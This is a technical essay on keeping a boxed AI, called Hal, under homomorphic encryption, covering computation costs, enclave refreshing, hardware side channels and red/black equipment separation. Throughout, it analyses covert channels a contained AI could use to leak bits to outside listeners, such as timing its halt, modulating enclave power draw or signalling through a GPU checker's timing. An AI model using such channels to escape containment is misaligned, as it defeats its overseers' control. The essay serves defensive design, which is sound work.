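Memory accounts for a large part of the computation, because every read has to work through all the addresses. For example, a program might have 65,536 memory words of 16 bits each, or 128 kilobytes. The evaluator uses the first encrypted address bit to choose between the two halves of the memory, which takes 32,768 selections for each bit position in a word. Each further address bit halves the remaining words, so the read takes 65,535 selections per bit position, or about a million for the whole word. At one millisecond per selection, the read would take about 17 minutes. Packing reduces the work, but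 the work still grows with the size of the memory.

The operators can pad the program with encrypted instructions that do nothing. For the running time, the interpreter keeps an encrypted bit h that becomes 1 when the program halts, and after every step it computes

new state = h·(old state) + (1 − h)·(next state).

If a program halts after ten steps, its state does not change for the rest of the run, but the evaluator keeps doing the same work.

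With too few steps, Hal may not finish, and with too many, the operators waste computation on idle steps. Decrypting h once a day and stopping when it is 1 would avoid the waste, but Hal could then send almost five bits over a 30-day run by choosing which day to stop.

Neural networks are easier to run this way than ordinary programs. Magri and colleagues point out that a network's layout and layer sizes are known in advance, and that inference (running a trained network) has no branches that depend on the data. The interpreter can therefore be just the layout, with encrypted weights. The operators can pad a small network to a standard size by adding weights of zero, because an encrypted zero looks like any other encrypted number, but this also means the evaluator can't skip the zeros.

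Some current models do branch on their input. Many large language models process each word with only a few of their subnetworks, called "experts", and the choice of experts depends on the word. Under encryption, the evaluator has to run all of them. The length of a language model's output also depends on the words it generates, so the operators have to fix the number of words in advance.

Encrypted weights make each multiplication slower, since both factors are now ciphertexts. In 2019 timings from the enclave paper discussed below, multiplying two ciphertexts with n = 4096 and shrinking the result took about 9 milliseconds on one processor core. One ciphertext can hold 4096 numbers, so a network with a trillion weights needs at least 244 million such multiplications to produce each word. That is about 25 days on one core, or 22 seconds on a hundred thousand cores, not counting other operations.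 Better hardware will reduce these times. Reyes Häusler, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor*, describe a design for reconfigurable chips that runs complete encrypted programs, though they say that encrypted computation is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

### How bootstrapping works

Much of the remaining cost comes from bootstrapping, which a long computation has to repeat whenever the errors grow too large.

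TFHE's method is fairly easy to follow in the second toy example, where q = 64, Δ = 32, s = (1, 0, 1), a = (17, 40, 9) and b = 60. Decryption computes b − a·s = 34, which rounds to the message 1. The evaluator writes all 64 possible answers around a circle, with a 1 at positions 16 to 47 and a 0 elsewhere. It then has to find the answer at position b − a·s without learning the position:

1. It starts at position 60, which is b. This number is public.
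2. It prepares two versions of the circle, one unchanged and one turned back by 17 places, and uses the encrypted first key bit to select between them. The bit is 1, so the position becomes 43, but the evaluator sees only a new ciphertext.
3. It does the same for 40 places with the second key bit. That bit is 0, so the position remains 43.
4. The third key bit is 1, and turning back 9 places leads to position 34, where the answer is 1.

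The evaluator now has a new encryption of 1. Its error comes from the selections, not the old ciphertext, so the error is small again if the selections add little. A 630-bit key needs 630 selections, all of which use only the encrypted key bits in the evaluation key.

### Refreshing ciphertexts in an enclave

A machine that has the secret key can refresh a ciphertext much faster by decrypting it and encrypting the message again. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Scalable Fully Homomorphic Encryption Through Light Trusted Computing Assistance*, built a system called TEEFHE that does this in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that runs code on plaintext while the hardware keeps other software out. They used Intel's version, SGX, which calls such a region an enclave. The system works as follows:

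1. The user checks by remote attestation that the enclave is genuine. In this procedure the processor signs a statement about the code it has loaded, using a key that Intel vouches for.
2. The user sends the secret key, the public key and the encryption settings to the enclave over a secure channel.
3. The user sends the encrypted data to ordinary machines, which compute on it homomorphically.
4. When the error in a ciphertext becomes too large, an ordinary machine sends it to the enclave.
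5. The enclave decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the message with fresh randomness and sends it back.
6. At the end the user receives the encrypted result and decrypts it.

The gain in speed was enormous:

| | Software only | With the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| One refresh, n = 16,384 | 35 minutes | 0.09 or 0.14 seconds (the paper gives both) |
| One refresh, n = 32,768 | 14 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| One training step of a disease-prediction model | 1.9 hours | 35 seconds |
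| Memory for that model | 50 GB | 0.23 GB |

The training figures are due more to smaller ciphertexts than to faster refreshing. Software bootstrapping is a long computation that needs large polynomials (n = 32,768 in this test), while the enclave can work with n = 2048. The comparison somewhat favors the enclave. Wang and colleagues used an unreleased software version they had requested from Microsoft, and TFHE could already refresh a single encrypted bit in under a tenth of a second. All the settings gave only 80-bit security, well below the 128 bits now usual.

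To find side channels, Wang and colleagues ran SEAL's encryption and decryption with different keys and messages and looked for places where the sequence of instructions or memory addresses changed. They rewrote that code without making it slower. The system estimates errors from the operations performed, so the timing of refresh requests doesn't depend on the data either. They concluded that an adversary learns nothing extra from the enclave.

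That conclusion is too strong for the adversary they describe, who has physical access to the machine. They checked branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions, but not power draw or radiation. The enclave transforms products of the secret key and known ciphertexts, as any decryptor does, and Aydin and Aysu read key coefficients from the power draw of SEAL's transform even though it ran in constant time. Each refresh repeats this operation. With n = 2048, one training step took 505 refreshes, so an attacker could record the same key in use more than 5,000 times in ten steps.

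Encrypting the weights doesn't solve this problem. In *Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Trusted Execution Technology*, Liu and Zhang (2023) describe a cloud server that continues training a model whose weights it can't read. The server knows only the model's layout, such as the number of layers. But a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server generates the keys, decrypts the results and refreshes ciphertexts. Refreshing matters more in training than in using a trained model, because the weights accumulate errors from one update to the next. Liu and Zhang state that homomorphic computation doesn't suffer from side-channel attacks, which is true of the part of the server that handles only ciphertext. They gave the TEE few tasks to reduce its exposure, but those include every task that uses the secret key.

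For a box, refreshing in an enclave is worse than decrypting an answer at the end. The enclave decrypts Hal's intermediate values while Hal is running, and Hal can choose those values to vary the processor's power draw. A refresh with n = 2048 took 5.5 milliseconds, so if Hal could send one bit per refresh, a single core would transmit about 180 bits a second. Nobody has measured such a channel, and it might be too faint to use. Bootstrapping would avoid it, because it refreshes ciphertexts without decrypting them.

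### Sending values back to the key holder

Other protocols return intermediate values to the client. Homomorphic schemes compute the weighted sums in a neural network well but struggle with the steps between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In the simplest version, the server sends the client the encrypted sums for one layer. The client decrypts them, replaces the negative numbers, encrypts the results and sends them back for the next layer. The client sees only values computed from its own data, although it could use them to work out the server's weights.

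More careful versions hide these values from the client with a random mask. Suppose messages are numbers modulo 4, the intermediate value is 3 and the server picks the mask 2. The server adds the mask under encryption, and the client decrypts the sum, which is 1 modulo 4. This tells the client nothing about the intermediate value, since every mask was equally likely. The two machines then use another protocol to compute the nonlinear step without revealing the 3 to either of them.

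Masking helps less against someone who can listen to both machines. The server now holds the mask in plaintext, so a listener who picks up the 2 from the server and the 1 from the client can subtract to get 3. Because the evaluator now holds a secret, the emissions argument applies to it only with a further claim about the distance between the two machines.

Another drawback of these protocols is the number of exchanges they need, which is about 100,000 for a network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words. In a box, the key holder would have to decrypt a ciphertext supplied by the evaluator in every exchange, giving anyone who controls the evaluator another opportunity for a reaction attack. The exchanges would also require a two-way connection for the whole run.

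### Attacks on enclave memory

The case for TEEs has weakened since Wang and colleagues built their system. In 2025 and 2026, several groups broke the TEEs in current servers with cheap circuit boards placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of parts | What the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Read protected data on servers with older memory |
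| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted keys that prove a TEE is genuine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | One brief visit and control of the host software | Took control of protected memory on Intel's TDX and forged proofs |

KU Leuven presented its Battering RAM attack as evidence that the hardware design remained exposed after earlier software fixes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits the deterministic memory encryption of server TEEs, in which the same data in the same place always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore compile a dictionary of ciphertexts, which homomorphic encryption prevents with fresh randomness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that makes the processor keep using old data, which works because the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted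 but not that it is up to date.

Forged attestation proofs are especially damaging to a design like TEEFHE, in which the user sends the secret key to any enclave that passes attestation. An attacker who can forge a proof receives the key without attacking an enclave that contains it.

The manufacturers consider such attacks outside the protection their products promise. Intel wrote that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against people with physical access, that it didn't plan to issue a vulnerability notice, and that customers should understand how well a platform is physically protected. It maintained the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses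 Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Attacks don't always require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only break of AMD's SEV-SNP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD treated this one as a vulnerability and released firmware updates.

None of these attacks targeted TEEFHE itself, which Wang and colleagues tested on an older, smaller processor. Chuang and colleagues call the memory encryption in server TEEs a step back from the earlier SGX design. A TEEFHE system built on a current server would have the newer weaknesses.

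### When the trade is reasonable

These designs are reasonable for ordinary cloud privacy, where a hospital, for example, mainly wants to keep a cloud company's staff and software away from its records. If software bootstrapping takes hours, the realistic alternative to an enclave may be to send the records unencrypted or skip the analysis. An enclave that only refreshes ciphertexts also runs far less code than one that does the whole analysis, so there is less to check for leaks. The physical attacks matter if the hospital distrusts the people who can open the server. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a TEE is in a secure data centre, which seems a sensible response. Keeping the weights in plaintext is even easier to defend when the cloud company owns the model and the customer only wants to hide the data.

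The operators of a box own the building and can keep strangers away from the memory modules, so the attacks of 2025 and 2026 may worry them less than they should worry a cloud customer. Their problem is that a TEE works on plaintext even when nobody attacks it. Memory encryption protects data on its way to and from the processor, but inside the processor the secret key and Hal's intermediate values are in plaintext. The emissions depend on those values, so the proof that the emissions are uninformative no longer holds once the enclave starts working.

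If the enclave were moved to a separate building, the emissions argument would cover the evaluator again, provided that the refreshed ciphertexts came back on a fixed schedule and nothing else from that building reached the evaluator. But the operators would then have a second machine to shield. It would decrypt Hal's intermediate values thousands of times during the run, and would need at least as much shielding as the machine that decrypts the final answer. With bootstrapping, or a leveled scheme for a shorter run, they need only the machine that decrypts the final answer.

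## Other processes on the same processor

An evaluator with no enclave and no readable weights can still share its processor with a program that handles plaintext. The operators might run the decryptor on a spare core to avoid paying for a second server, or a cloud company might rent the spare cores to someone else. The operating system stops each program from reading the other's memory, but they share hardware, so what one program does can change how fast the other runs.

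### What the programs share

| Shared part | Purpose | How one program affects another |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Keeps copies of recently used memory near the processor | New data pushes out the other program's data, which then takes longer to read |
| Translation buffer (TLB) | Keeps recent translations of a program's addresses into physical ones | New entries push out old ones |
| Branch predictor | Predicts jumps so that the processor can work ahead | One program's jumps can change the predictions for the other |
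| Prefetcher | Loads data that a program will probably need next | The loaded data takes up cache space |
| Memory controller | Handles reads and writes to main memory | Requests wait behind each other |
| Clock control | Slows the processor when it reaches its power limit | Heavy work on one core can slow the others |
| Accelerators | Do specialized work, such as multiplying matrices | Programs compete for their memory, and an idle unit may restart slowly |

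The contents and settings of these parts are the chip's microarchitectural state. A program usually can't read this state, but it can often work out part of it by timing its own operations.

The following example builds on one in *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025). A small cache has four sets, numbered 0 to 3, each with room for two lines (short blocks of memory). A line's address modulo 4 determines its set. In this example, reading a line takes 40 clock cycles if it is in the cache and 200 if it is not. An attacker runs a spy program on the same chip to learn a secret number k between 0 and 3, which the decryptor uses to look up an entry in a table at addresses 100 to 103.

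1. The spy reads eight lines of its own, two for each set, which fills the cache.
2. The decryptor reads address 100 + k. Since 100 is divisible by 4, this line goes into set k and pushes out one of the spy's lines.
3. The spy reads its lines again in reverse order and times each set.

If the four sets take 80, 80, 240 and 80 cycles to read, one line is missing from set 2. The spy can therefore infer that k = 2 after reading only its own memory.

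Two programs can also use the cache as a covert channel to communicate on purpose. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes the usual method on ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs). The sender pushes the receiver's lines out of one cache set to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0.

### Which way the secret travels

Hal can't send signals through the cache like this. The interpreter reads the same addresses in the same order for every program of a given size, so a spy process beside the evaluator would record the same cache pattern for Hal as for a harmless program of the same size.

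Some of the evaluator's activity varies with its data. For example, a multiplication routine may take an extra step when a ciphertext number is large, and the processor may slow down slightly for ciphertexts with many 1s. But these effects depend only on ciphertext bits, which a simulator also has.

*Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) is more cautious about a related scheme that hides a real function among decoys. In an idealized model, the machine does the same work at every position, so its execution trace contains no information about which position is real. The paper treats leakage from real caches and timing as something to measure rather than assume to be zero. That is the right approach if the machine stores the real position unencrypted. If it holds only ciphertext, its trace may well contain information about the message, but an efficient observer can't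 extract it.

The danger comes from another process that has the secret key. In the cache example, suppose the eight lines belong to the evaluator instead of a spy. The evaluator doesn't time its reads, but the decryptor's lookup still evicts one of the evaluator's lines. The evaluator's next pass over set 2 takes 240 cycles instead of 80, which delays everything after it by 160 cycles, or 40 nanoseconds on a 4 GHz processor. Someone recording the evaluator's radiation might see which part of the pass was slow and learn k. The evaluator's emissions then contain part of a secret that the evaluator never held, even though its software works correctly.

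Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a key leaking through a homomorphic evaluator in this way. Many small delays from other causes would partly hide such a leak, but the proof no longer rules it out.

Hal still can't read the leaked key from inside the box, but it may be able to influence the leak. If the decryptor handles Hal's answers while the evaluator is running on the same chip, their text can affect how the decryptor uses the cache, which in turn affects the evaluator's timing. The evaluator would then be a second place to pick up a signal that Hal sends through the decryptor.

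A neighbouring process that holds no secrets is much less of a problem, since an attacker could run the same program. Even a process with its own secrets, such as a company's payroll, doesn't reveal which program is in the box if its data is unrelated to the box. The evaluator's emissions might reveal some salaries, but protecting those is the payroll owner's responsibility.

A process that appears harmless may be spying on other processes on the same processor. It can learn only ciphertext if the evaluator runs there without the decryptor, but if the decryptor is also on the chip, the process can time it directly, without an antenna to pick up its emissions.

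### A missing subtraction in SEAL

It is feasible for a process to spy on homomorphic decryption software running on the same processor. In *Cache-Timing Attack on the SEAL Homomorphic Encryption Library*, Cheng, Danger and colleagues (2022) found that SEAL's modular multiplication varied in how long it took, and showed experimentally that an attacker could exploit this.

Dividing by q is slow, so SEAL uses Barrett reduction instead. To reduce a product x modulo q, it multiplies x by a stored approximation of 1/q, drops the fractional part and subtracts that many multiples of q. The approximation is slightly too small, so the result is sometimes still q or more, and the code has to subtract q again. SEAL decided whether to do this with C++'s ternary operator, which picks one of two values depending on a condition. The compiler can turn this into a branch, so that the processor executes different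 instructions in the two cases, and another process on the same processor can find out from the cache which ones ran.

In this example, q = 13 and the code approximates 1/13 by 19/256. The decryptor multiplies a ciphertext number, 8, by a secret key number s. If s is 5, the product is 40, and 40 × 19/256 is about 2.97, which the code rounds down to 2. Subtracting two 13s from 40 leaves 14, so the code subtracts another 13 to get 1. Of the 13 possible values of s, only 5 and 10 require this extra subtraction. A second ciphertext number, 4, distinguishes them because only 4 × 10 requires the extra subtraction.

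The numbers in a real key have far more possible values. According to Ghaleb and Buchanan, the attack treats each extra subtraction as an integer equation that narrows the range. As few as eight ciphertexts that trigger the subtraction are enough to leave a single candidate. The attacker may have to observe more than eight decryptions, since not every ciphertext triggers it.

The evaluator also multiplies numbers modulo q, far more often than the decryptor does. But both factors in the evaluator's multiplications come from ciphertexts or the public evaluation key, so the extra subtractions reveal nothing secret.

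Cheng and colleagues proposed computing both results every time and selecting one with bitwise operations. If r is the first result, the code builds a mask that is all 1s when r is at least q and all 0s otherwise, and returns

(mask AND (r − q)) OR (NOT mask AND r).

In the example, r is 14 and r − q is 1, so the mask selects 1. The processor executes the same instructions for every r.

A compiler can undo this fix. The Clang compiler recognizes the pattern as a choice between two values and sometimes turns it back into a branch, according to *Add a value barrier to constant-time selects*, a change note for BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library. BoringSSL's developers added instructions that keep the compiler from making optimizations based on the mask. In *RFC*, a post on the forum of OpenFHE, another homomorphic library, the contributor bader proposed a similar change to the code that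 decryption uses, and a maintainer invited bader to submit it for review. Anyone who builds a decryptor should therefore inspect the compiled program as well as the source code.

### Why constant-time code still leaks

Programmers call code constant-time if no secret affects a branch, a memory address or the input of a variable-time instruction such as division. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* begin with a similar rule, that running time should not depend on secret values. A decryptor that followed these rules would not have leaked k in the cache example, because it would have read all four table entries every time.

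The rules for constant-time code assume that the processor executes only what the program specifies. Modern processors predict how a test will turn out and execute instructions before the result is known. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded stays in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker deliberately causes a wrong prediction so that the processor briefly uses a secret as an address. The cache then reveals the secret, even though the program's correct execution never uses it as an address. A decryptor needs a software or hardware defence against Spectre in addition to constant-time code.

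*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that a processor's clock speed can depend on the data it handles, even if the number of clock cycles does not. Data with more 1s takes slightly more power, and a processor at its power limit slows down to compensate. In one test, an Intel i7-9700 repeatedly shifted the bits of a stored number. Its clock moved between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz and spent more time at the lower speed when the number had more 1s. A task of 44 billion cycles takes 10 seconds at 4.4 GHz and 10.23 seconds at 4.3 GHz, a difference that someone can measure over a network.

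They used this effect to recover keys from SIKE, an encryption scheme that was then a candidate for standardization. They sent specially made ciphertexts that caused thousands of operations on zeros if a guess about one key bit was right, so the processor used less power and finished sooner. The attack recovered full keys from Cloudflare's and Microsoft's constant-time libraries in 36 and 89 hours, respectively. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE by an unrelated method, but the effect doesn't depend on SIKE. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a version of the attack for lattice schemes that obtained hints about intermediate values in the number theoretic transform, which a homomorphic decryptor also uses.

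Running the evaluator on the same chip as the decryptor may worsen leaks through clock speed. In the *Hertzbleed* tests, some instructions used too little power to slow the clock, so Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues ran a constant extra workload to push the processor to its power limit. A homomorphic evaluator that keeps every other core busy for weeks could have the same effect. The decryptor's data would then change the speed of the whole chip, including the cores running the evaluator.

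Intel and AMD did not plan to fix this in the processor's internal code, according to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*. Disabling the boost feature kept the clock constant in the researchers' experiments, but they don't recommend it in general because it slows the machine considerably and some systems may still change speed. The slowdown hardly matters for a decryptor that handles a few ciphertexts a day.

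Fixing the clock speed doesn't prevent every leak caused by power management. *GATEBLEED* (2025) examines AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel cores. The unit powers down in stages when idle, and the further it has powered down, the longer its next operation takes. This happened at every clock speed. Suppose an AI that checks Hal's decrypted answers uses AMX, and the evaluator then runs on the same core. If the evaluator also uses AMX, the time its first AMX operation takes could reveal how recently the checker used the unit.

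### Data that looks like an address

*GoFetch*, published in March 2024, exploits data memory-dependent prefetchers (DMPs). An ordinary prefetcher predicts the next address from the addresses a program has already used, but a DMP also examines the data in memory. If a number there looks like an address, the DMP loads the data at that address into the cache, and another process on the same processor can detect the newly loaded line by timing cache accesses.

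Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the processor's data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) can do so on its own. In *GoFetch*, attackers chose inputs that would put an address-like number in the victim's memory only if they had guessed some key bits correctly. They recovered keys on Apple's M1 processor from several constant-time programs, including one for the lattice scheme Kyber. Nobody has reported the attack on a homomorphic decryptor. It looks plausible if the attacker can choose what the machine decrypts, but each program needs its own analysis.

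The prefetcher does no harm on an evaluator that holds only ciphertext. *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's DMP compares 24 bits of each 64-bit number with the address where the number is stored. A random 64-bit number would pass this comparison about once in 17 million tries, so an evaluator that handled such numbers would trigger the prefetcher fairly often. A spy who detected this would learn something about the ciphertext, which is public anyway.

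A DMP can also leak a secret that no program is using, which is another exception to Micali and Reyzin's assumption that only the bits a computation accesses can leak. A key in the decryptor's memory may therefore be exposed even between decryptions.

Sharma, Grossman and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *SplittingSecrets*, report that Arm's setting for data-independent timing disables the data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. Only the operating system's kernel can change Intel's equivalent setting, and they know of no operating system that lets ordinary programs request it. As an alternative to disabling the DMP, their compiler tool stores each secret in 32-bit pieces, each next to 32 fixed bits that make the combined 64-bit value an invalid address.

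Some proposals disable the prefetcher only while a program handles secrets, but Sprengers and colleagues found that this leaves gaps. A processor fetches memory in blocks of, say, 64 bytes, so reading a harmless number later may bring in a secret stored beside it, which the prefetcher then scans. An ordinary prefetcher may also fetch a secret that no program requested. The researchers designed hardware that ignores any data marked as secret, which added 0.5% to chip area and slowed programs by 0.36% on average. But they built it on a research processor, so operators of a box can't yet buy it.

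### Separate GPUs in one machine

Several recent attacks cross the boundary between programs that run on separate accelerators, such as the individual GPUs that cloud companies rent out in a shared server. *NVBleed* (2025) used the link that joins Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia can also divide one GPU into partitions for different customers, and *PAGE404* (2026) cites Migraine, an attack on these partitions that exploits competition over page faults (requests for memory that the hardware has to fetch from elsewhere).

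*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a program on one GPU times reads from its own buffer in the server's main memory. When another GPU writes to main memory, the hardware has to look up the location of each page that GPU writes to. These lookups go through the same memory controller and delay the attacker's reads. The attack requires neither a link between the GPUs nor a shared GPU.

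The delay depended mainly on how many different pages the other GPU used. At 4 GB per second, spreading the data over many pages made the reads about 80 nanoseconds slower, while reusing a few pages had almost no effect. Turning off address translation for devices eliminated the signal, and using separate memory controllers for the two GPUs nearly eliminated it.

The channel carried 20 bits per second with almost no errors when the sender cooperated. At that rate, malicious software on the key holder's GPU could send a 104,000-bit homomorphic key in about 87 minutes.

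The channel also worked without a cooperating sender. Song and colleagues estimated the length of a language model's answers from how long the slow reads lasted. For models that refuse requests briefly, they could also tell whether the model had refused, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for refusals and for ordinary answers, so guessing gives 50%.)

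This matters if an AI checker screens Hal's decrypted answers on one GPU while the homomorphic evaluator runs on another. The evaluator handles large ciphertexts, and if it keeps them in main memory, its reads resemble the attacker's. Those reads would slow down while the checker was writing, so a listener might learn the checker's verdict from the evaluator's radiation. Hal chooses the answers, so it could send the listener about one bit with each.

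The attack requires long, steady transfers to main memory, and a typical production system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little information to use. About a third of attempts on a newly started victim failed because the attacker couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began. An evaluator's emissions would be noisier than direct timing, though a run lasting months gives a listener a lot of data.

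### A neighbour that flips bits

Another process on the same processor can also change the evaluator's data. Reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can flip some of the bits in the next row, an effect known as Rowhammer. *ShadowScope* (2025) cites work by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showing that Rowhammer attacks are practical on GPU memory.

As in the earlier example of a hardware fault, one flipped bit in a ciphertext can change its message, so the neighbour doesn't need the key to alter a result. If it could reliably flip chosen bits, it might use this to pass messages to Hal.

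If a neighbouring process flips bits in the evaluator's computation, the evaluator's emissions still reveal nothing as long as the neighbour holds no secret, because the attacker in the guessing game could flip the same bits. The flipped bits can make the result wrong, however, and any reaction to a wrong answer could help an attacker carry out a reaction attack. Comparing the outputs of two separate machines would catch most such changes.

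### How much each defence closes

The main defences, from weakest to strongest, leave different channels open:

| Defence | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Branches, addresses and instruction times that depend on secrets | Speculation, clock speed and prefetchers that examine data |
| Cache partitioning | Competition for cache space | Translation buffers, predictors, the memory controller and clock speed |
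| Dedicated cores | State inside one core, such as its predictors | Shared caches, the memory controller and the chip's power limit |
| Dedicated machines | All shared microarchitectural state | Power lines, radiation, heat and network timing |

Constant-time code is cheap compared with new hardware. Machines that hold keys need it wherever they are, but an isolated evaluator doesn't need it for secrecy. In the documentation of a Rust library for writing constant-time code, lovecruft and de Valence warn that resistance to side channels is "not a property of software alone".

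In the cache example, partitioning would give sets 0 and 1 to the decryptor and sets 2 and 3 to the evaluator, so neither could push out the other's lines. But every other shared part would need similar treatment. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) cites *Translation Leak-aside Buffer*, which describes an attack that defeats cache protections by using the translation buffer instead.

Dedicated cores help against attacks that need both programs on the same core, but they do little against attacks through other parts of the chip. Schneier's *Hardware Vulnerability in Apple's M-Series Chips* reports that the GoFetch attack worked between separate cores in the same cluster (a group of cores that share some hardware). *Memory Under Siege* (2025) describes MemJam, an attack that leaks information between cores through competition for memory. Combining dedicated cores with a partitioned cache prevents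 more leaks than either does alone, but the decryptor and the evaluator still share a memory controller and a power limit. Separate processors with their own memory controllers would remove most of this sharing, though both would still depend on the same circuit board and power supply.

The designers of a box have little reason to rely on these partial measures. Cloud companies run different customers' programs on the same hardware because idle hardware costs money, but a decryptor that handles a few ciphertexts can run on its own small, cheap computer. Buying one is far easier than showing that two programs on a modern chip don't affect each other.

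The operators could also take turns on one machine, decrypting only after the evaluator has stopped. This prevents the decryptor from affecting the evaluator's timing during the run, but the machine then holds the key and may keep copies of it in memory or on disk, so it shouldn't go back to evaluating ciphertexts under that key. If the two run on separate machines from the start, the decryptor can affect the evaluator only through whatever connects them, such as network cables, power lines and the air.

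## Laying out the hardware so that only ciphertext reaches the evaluator

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with the Bell 131-B2, which mixed each message with a key on paper tape. A teleprinter character has five bits, and the machine flipped each bit where the key had a 1. For example, the character 10100 with the key 01101 gave 11001. If the key is random and never reused, 11001 could stand for any of the 32 possible characters. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website about the history of encryption, rightly calls such a cipher unbreakable.

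In 1943 a researcher at Bell noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time a 131-B2 advanced, and found that the spikes revealed the plaintext of the message it was encrypting. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, the Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the spikes in practice, so Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps code room. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plaintext.

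Bell suggested shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its signals with electrical noise. Bell built a version with shielding and filters, but the enclosure trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each code room. An eavesdropper at the edge of that zone would have been about 50 feet from the machine, closer than Bell's engineers had been on Varick Street.

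Later attempts to fix the machines also failed. Engineers modified teleprinters so that all the relays operated together, which produced one spike per character instead of five. The size of the spike still depended on the character, so analysts could quickly identify each one.

### How far the signals carried

Retellings of this story often give the wrong distances. The NSA history and a set of NSA lectures released by the Department of Defense contain these figures:

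| Event or test | Distance | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's engineers read a 131-B2 on Varick Street | About 80 feet (24 m) | Across a street |
| The CIA read a 131-B2 in 1951 | About a quarter mile (400 m) | Along its signal line |
| Typical teleprinters and mixers without countermeasures | Hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet (61 m) | Through the air |
| Flexowriters, a kind of automatic typewriter | Up to 3,200 feet (975 m) | Through the air |

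Cipher Machines and Cryptology gives half a mile for the CIA's interception, twice the distance in the NSA history. Terrisse, the designer of a cryptographic box, first wrote that eavesdroppers could read the 131-B2 from more than 800 metres away, and later added that the figure had no credible source. The figure may come from a general remark in the NSA history that some machines' emissions travel half a mile or more through the air, which isn't a measurement of the 131-B2.

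A signal's route matters as much as the distance it travels. The CIA's quarter mile was along a wire, so it doesn't show how far the machine's radio signals carried. After the CIA's discovery, engineers installed filters that worked fairly well on the wires, but the machine still radiated through the air.

The safety zones weren't based on measurements either. In the 1950s, military intelligence sites had to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teleprinters at once to hide the signals, or get a waiver. The NSA history calls the 200 feet "quite arbitrary" because it was the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain.

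### Red and black equipment

The layout rule that lasted requires installers to keep red equipment, which handles plaintext, apart from black equipment, which handles only ciphertext or unclassified data. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook, distinguishes this rule from TEMPEST, its name for the measures that control revealing emissions, which can be too strong even in a building with proper red/black separation.

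In a homomorphic box, the red side handles plaintext. It includes the machines that make keys, encrypt Hal, decrypt the result and read it. The evaluator is on the black side, which handles ciphertext. The evaluation key also belongs on the black side, although a red machine makes it.

NSTISS's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from a US government committee on the security of classified systems, treats separation as partly physical and partly electrical. Physical separation keeps red signals from jumping to black equipment through the air. Electrical separation means that every signal wire from a red device leads to another red device or goes through encryption first. The guidance includes these minimum distances:

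| Red item | Black item | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that meets the strictest emission limit | Equipment or power lines | 50 cm |
| Other processors | Equipment or power lines | 1 m |
| Cable | Power lines, or cables that leave the site | 5 cm |
| Cable running parallel for more than 30 m | The same lines and cables | 15 cm |
| Processor that doesn't meet the strictest limit | Radio transmitters | 3 m |

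Similar figures are still in use. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025) reproduces a US defence checklist for tactical settings that requires one metre between red equipment and black equipment with lines to a radio transmitter. For cables, the checklist has the same 5 and 15 centimetres. It also includes an instruction for inspectors to consult a certified specialist, who may require more.

The distances depend on the site's inspectable space, the surrounding area in which eavesdropping is impractical or the authorities can find and remove a listener. Once that space extends more than 100 metres, the guidance requires a gap only between red processors and certain black lines, such as those that leave the site or connect to a transmitter. This is sensible for keeping secrets from outsiders, who can't get close, but it's too lenient for a box. A decryptor beside the evaluator still affects the evaluator's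 emissions, and the argument that those emissions are harmless has to hold even if someone reads all of them.

The power rules have a similar gap. Red power lines shouldn't feed any black equipment, but NSTISS considers filters unnecessary if the site's transformer is inside the inspectable space and supplies an average of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A large evaluator alone could draw that much. The operators could then power the decryptor from the same transformer without a filter, and the evaluator's supply voltage would vary with the decryptor's work.

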